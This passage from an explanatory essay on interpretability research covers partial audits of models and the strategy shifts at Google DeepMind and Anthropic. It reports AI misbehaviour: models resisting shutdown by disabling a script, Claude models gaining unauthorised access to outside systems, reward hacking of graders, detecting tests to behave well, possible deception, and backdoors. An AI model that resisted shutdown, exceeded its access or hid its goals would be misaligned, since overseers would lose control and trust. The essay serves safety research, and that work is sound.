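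| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | 10 GPU-hours (8 billion parameters) | A false or vague answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | A free description | 576 GPU-hours after initial training (27 billion) | Invented details |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | About 8 GPU-hours, using four prompts (397 billion) | Meaningless tokens or missing concepts |
| Attribution graph | Weighted steps towards an answer | A dictionary of up to 30 million features | Large error terms |

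The lens also takes less compute to run, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The last column matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why Claude refused the scrambled malware request, but the error terms in the graph clearly showed that their explanation was incomplete. A verbaliser, by contrast, writes fluent paragraphs whether or not it can interpret the activation. Explanations based directly on weights, like the one for curve detectors, have a further advantage because the weights are the same for every input.

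### Using each approach to check the other

Jenner suggested several ways to combine high-level explanations with close study of small parts. Researchers could first divide a network into modules, then explain the modules in parallel. A correct guess about the high-level algorithm would also make the details easier to interpret. For example, someone who suspects that a group of neurons searches through possible moves knows what kinds of steps to look for.

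Nobody has divided a large language model into modules that are this useful, but researchers have begun to combine the approaches in other ways. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then gone back to its own result. An attribution graph confirmed this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and outweighed the feature for the calculator's answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but the graph doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

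Close study of small parts can also show where to apply a top-down method. When the team replaced the activation for the planned rhyme in Opus 4.6, instead of adding a difference to it, nothing changed. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the plan. The choice of layer also mattered when the team audited a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a relevant feature, revealed the model's motive to exploit these flaws. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the flaws but not the motive.

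A high-level account can also point to components worth explaining. The workspace researchers selected the 1 percent of attention heads that most strongly and accurately copy lens directions from one position to another. They then tested whether the model could report a concept that they had inserted into its activations. Ablating the selected heads cut the success rate from 54 to 9 percent but hardly changed ordinary text prediction. Ablating the same number of random heads didn't reduce the success rate. Nobody has yet explained the selected heads as thoroughly as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, but they would be a good place to start, because researchers already know that reporting inserted concepts depends on them.

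Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail for different reasons. Nanda expects natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens to be correlated because both rely on how a model represents words, so both could miss a concept that is hard to put into words. Researchers can use circuit methods to test an account from either method without relying on words, by changing the components it points to and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

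## What a partly understood model can assure, and what laboratories now pursue

Companies release models that nobody can fully explain, so they need to know which safety claims a partial explanation can support. Researchers need only one example to show that a model contains a circuit that deceives users, but they have to account for the whole model to show that nothing in it does. Even a rigorous explanation of one part doesn't rule out deception elsewhere.

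The trillion-parameter model in Olah's estimate has 20 million circuits of 50,000 parameters each. Suppose researchers had perfect explanations of 2,000 of these circuits, chosen at random. If a single circuit were responsible for the deception, the chance that they had explained it would be 1 in 10,000. If the deception were spread over 0.1 percent of the model, or 20,000 circuits, they would have an 86 percent chance of having explained at least one of them. But they would probably have explained only about two, and might not recognise that these were involved in the deception. In practice, researchers usually choose circuits that look simple, which may make their chances worse.

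Ordinary testing has a similar gap. Olah gives the example of a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well because it detects that it is in training, then pursues other goals once it detects that it isn't. Such a model would also behave well in tests, so Olah wanted auditors to read the algorithm itself.

A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that a person who looks up the relevant part of a model whenever a question arises would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. For example, someone who had explained only the name mover heads in GPT-2 small would expect a bigger lead for "Mary" than the model gives, because other heads lower it.

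### Auditing a small region or a small change

Olah imagined a model in which social reasoning takes place in only 0.1 percent of the network. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to show that this part is not used to deceive anyone and that the rest cannot be. The second task covers 99.9 percent of the model, but it may be easier than a full explanation because the auditor would only have to rule out social reasoning there.

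The obvious test is to remove the region and see whether the ability disappears, but existing results suggest that this will rarely be conclusive. In Anthropic's workspace experiments, ablating the heads that seemed to carry reportable concepts weakened the model's ability to report them but didn't remove it. Other heads can also take over the function of the ablated ones, and the test covers only the inputs that researchers try.

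The size of the region also depends on what counts as deception. Olah suggests two definitions. Under the weaker one, a model deceives if it produces a statement it represents as false, so an auditor would have to examine how the model represents facts on every subject. Under the stronger one, the model must also represent a listener it aims to persuade. Only the stronger definition clearly requires social reasoning.

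Olah also suggests auditing only the differences between two models, much as programmers review only the lines that have changed. The reasoning is that if the old model is safe and the changes introduce nothing harmful, the new model is safe too. This requires an old model known to be safe, and nobody has established that any large model is safe in this sense. A small change can also activate something harmful that was already in the old model, just as a harmless-looking new line of code can call a dangerous function that nothing used before.

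This concern is realistic, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of data) reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar finding from a project that compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two models made much the same predictions except at a few points, such as the start of sentences beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its approach. The base model could also reconsider reasonably well when given the word "Wait".

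So the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. One sentence could describe the difference between the models, but most of the ability came from the base model, which nobody had explained.

Comparing models is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models that had deliberately been given harmful training, including some with backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model and built methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights.

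They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the models' lower scores on a test of that knowledge did not mean it was gone.

### Warnings and clean results

A single clear finding can justify delaying a release, even if researchers understand nothing else about the model. One confirmed case of a model thinking deceitful thoughts would also change the debate about deceptive AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this debate was so polarised partly because nobody had caught a model "red-handed".

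Smith and colleagues describe a warning of this kind from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Jack Lindsey's team suspected that the model could tell it was being tested, so they steered it away from representing its situation as an evaluation. It then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the steering itself might have caused the misbehaviour, but consider this unlikely. Either way, Anthropic had good reason to stop trusting the original test results.

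An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw and the audit never gives a false alarm. If the audit catches 80 percent of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If it catches only 10 percent of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But Smith and colleagues point out that in one well-known exercise, the investigators also received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a harder test, in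 which agents that could read natural language descriptions of activations sometimes identified a planted problem without access to the training data.

Planted flaws show only how well a method finds the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant. Circuits that have already been explained can help, because they provide known answers about mechanisms that developed naturally. To test a method that needs few resources, a researcher can apply it to one of these circuits and count its mistakes.

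However, the explained circuits are probably the easiest to read. Smith and colleagues suspect that networks consist of some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on the tail. If they are right, a method that is 95 percent accurate on explained circuits could be much worse elsewhere. Explaining even a few randomly chosen parts would give a fairer estimate of the method's accuracy.

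### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

These uses of partial understanding don't require a complete explanation of a model. In December 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's team, including Neel Nanda and Lewis Smith, announced that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda once dreamed of is "probably dead".

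The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It saw no sign that the errors of learned dictionaries would go away. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in their error, so the error can't be only noise. Models compensate for ablations, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Models trained to be interpretable look too expensive to compete with leading ones.

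Important behaviour had also become more complicated. A model may now write a long chain of reasoning, use a tool, read the result and continue. Each token is chosen partly at random and becomes input for everything that follows, so even a perfect circuit for one token explains only a tiny part of the behaviour. But newer models do things that used to be hypothetical, such as recognising when they are being tested or exploiting flaws in their training, so researchers can study these behaviours directly.

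The team now measures progress with proxy tasks. These are tasks on current models, chosen so that success is evidence of progress on a problem expected in future models. For example, identifying a goal that other researchers planted in a current model might serve as a proxy for finding the hidden goals of powerful AI. When exploring without a definite task, the team aims for signs of progress within about two weeks and drops the idea if it sees none.

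The change was partly a response to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving the balance between the autoencoders' accuracy and sparsity, but it was never clear what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from the experiments on harmful requests and other practical tasks. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the best steering method used a direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that month, Nanda (2025) used this audit to argue that researchers should ground their work in concrete tasks.

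Another example was studied without examining the model's internals. Partway through a series of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that requesting the next one would lead to its shutdown. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers who saw only this behaviour might have concluded that the model wanted to survive.

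The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in Gemini, but not necessarily in other models. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour.

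A commenter on the Smith post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone shown that they would be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already has more of this work than its value justifies. It also says that reverse engineering should continue as "one bet among several".

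The comparison with Newton is less persuasive than it sounds because it considers only a successful discovery, and many other long, undirected projects produced nothing. But the team's own rule also has a drawback, because a two-week deadline might have ended Nanda and colleagues' work explaining modular addition and the detailed work on curve detectors. Researchers learned how to test explanations from both.

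### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days later, Gao replied in a personal post, disputing reports that ambitious interpretability was dead. Gao compares current methods to finding a fault in a program by having it print messages at various points. Each message gives a little information, and a programmer can easily put the pieces together wrongly. With a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, the programmer may notice that several assumptions were false. Gao expects a full explanation to help most when a model's behaviour can't distinguish two possibilities, such as whether or not it is scheming.

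The other reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models. Gao compares using a safety method that nobody understands to repairing software by changing settings until it works again. Such a repair may fail without warning when the software changes. If researchers know why a method works, they are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

Some readers added that practical methods may become less reliable with use. Suppose a developer uses a tool to detect signs of deception, then trains the model until the signs disappear. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the tool misses. An explanation of what causes the deception could let developers fix it, and might be harder to evade than a tool that only finds a harmful direction in the model's current activations.

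Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers currently use weaker ones and can gradually make them stricter. However, a paper that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier papers, so Gao thinks the field should value rigour more.

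The disagreement with DeepMind is therefore partly about what counts as progress. A test that gives every method zero can't show which one is better, and passing a slightly stricter test may bring no practical benefit. A practical task can show which method works best today, but it rewards methods even when nobody understands why they work. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 provided a useful warning, but it didn't show what else in the model could cause the same behaviour.

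The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure thought no person could ever answer arbitrary questions about a model with certainty, because the model contains too much detail. The commenter had been more hopeful about good approximate arguments, but backup heads and negative heads made these look difficult too. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue, because it might produce new tools and some of it is more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

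### Anthropic's goal and its new priorities

Anthropic had been the leading company pursuing full understanding. In 2025 Amodei compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan a model for problems such as deception or a tendency to seek power, change its training, and scan it again. His target was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

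That target is less demanding than a guarantee. A tool that detects most problems still misses some, and how much a clean result shows depends on the tool's detection rate. Amodei also acknowledged that much remained to be found. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, it had found at most about 3 percent of them, even assuming that each feature matched a real concept.

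Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had aimed to explain models fully by splitting them into components and describing how those interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

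Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's investigation of the shutdown problem relied on reading what Gemini wrote. If future models write down less of their thinking, researchers will need methods that read activations, such as the Jacobian lens, and will need to know how often those methods are wrong.

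Another reason is that real incidents now need investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. What such an incident shows depends heavily on whether the model believed it was attacking a real system, and the model's actions alone may not settle that question.

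The search for these incidents also shows how easily a negative result can be wrong. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This larger search found nothing else of similar severity. Transcripts are a finite record that a company can search again, but a claim about what a model will do in future also covers situations that haven't happened.

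Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now, and they don't show that full understanding is impossible. The new priorities may suit Amodei's target better than the old ones, because a company can detect many problems without explaining an entire model. But nobody can yet say what share of a model's problems current tools detect, because nobody has a complete list of them.

OpenAI has also turned to outside interpretability researchers. In November 2026 it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations will examine its work from inside the company, each within an agreed scope. One is Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata works. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

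The two companies had also discussed an acquisition or a partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during those talks. This commercial interest in reading neurons directly isn't evidence that the idea is correct, but the agreement could help test it if Goodfire gets enough access to check its methods on OpenAI's models.

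### Three questions that the debate merges

People who argue about ambitious interpretability often have different questions in mind. They may be asking whether researchers should seek a full explanation of a model, whether they should build it one part at a time, or whether they can finish it before it is needed. Someone can consistently answer yes to any of these and no to another.

Whether to seek full understanding of a model depends on what people want to claim about it. Ruling out deception requires something close to a full account, or a convincing reason to exclude most of the model, while explaining why a model attacked a server may require only a few facts about that case. Gao and the DeepMind team disagree mainly about how long the less complete methods will keep working. Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models shows how far away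 a full account is, but not whether it would be worth having.

Researchers who want full understanding differ on how to reach it. Anthropic sought it for years mostly by splitting whole models into components, while Gao hopes to get there through a series of small, interpretable models. The errors of learned dictionaries are therefore a strong objection to Anthropic's route but a much weaker one to explaining neurons and their neighbours. Attention heads that compensate for ablations are a problem for both. Researchers who give up on a complete account can still explain a few parts rigorously, either because those parts are involved in a dangerous behaviour or because the explanations can be used to check methods that take less work.

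Time affects the decision even for people who agree on the other two questions. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and cares especially about the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. But it says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so its case against the old approach depends only partly on short timelines. One reader who defended ambitious research thought it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Agents that explain circuits might shorten that time considerably if people or other programs can check their work.

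In 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies would have a lead of one or two years and could use part of it to work on interpretability before going further. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, using a full two-year lead would delay it until 2029, a year before the earliest date in his estimate for interpretability, 2030.
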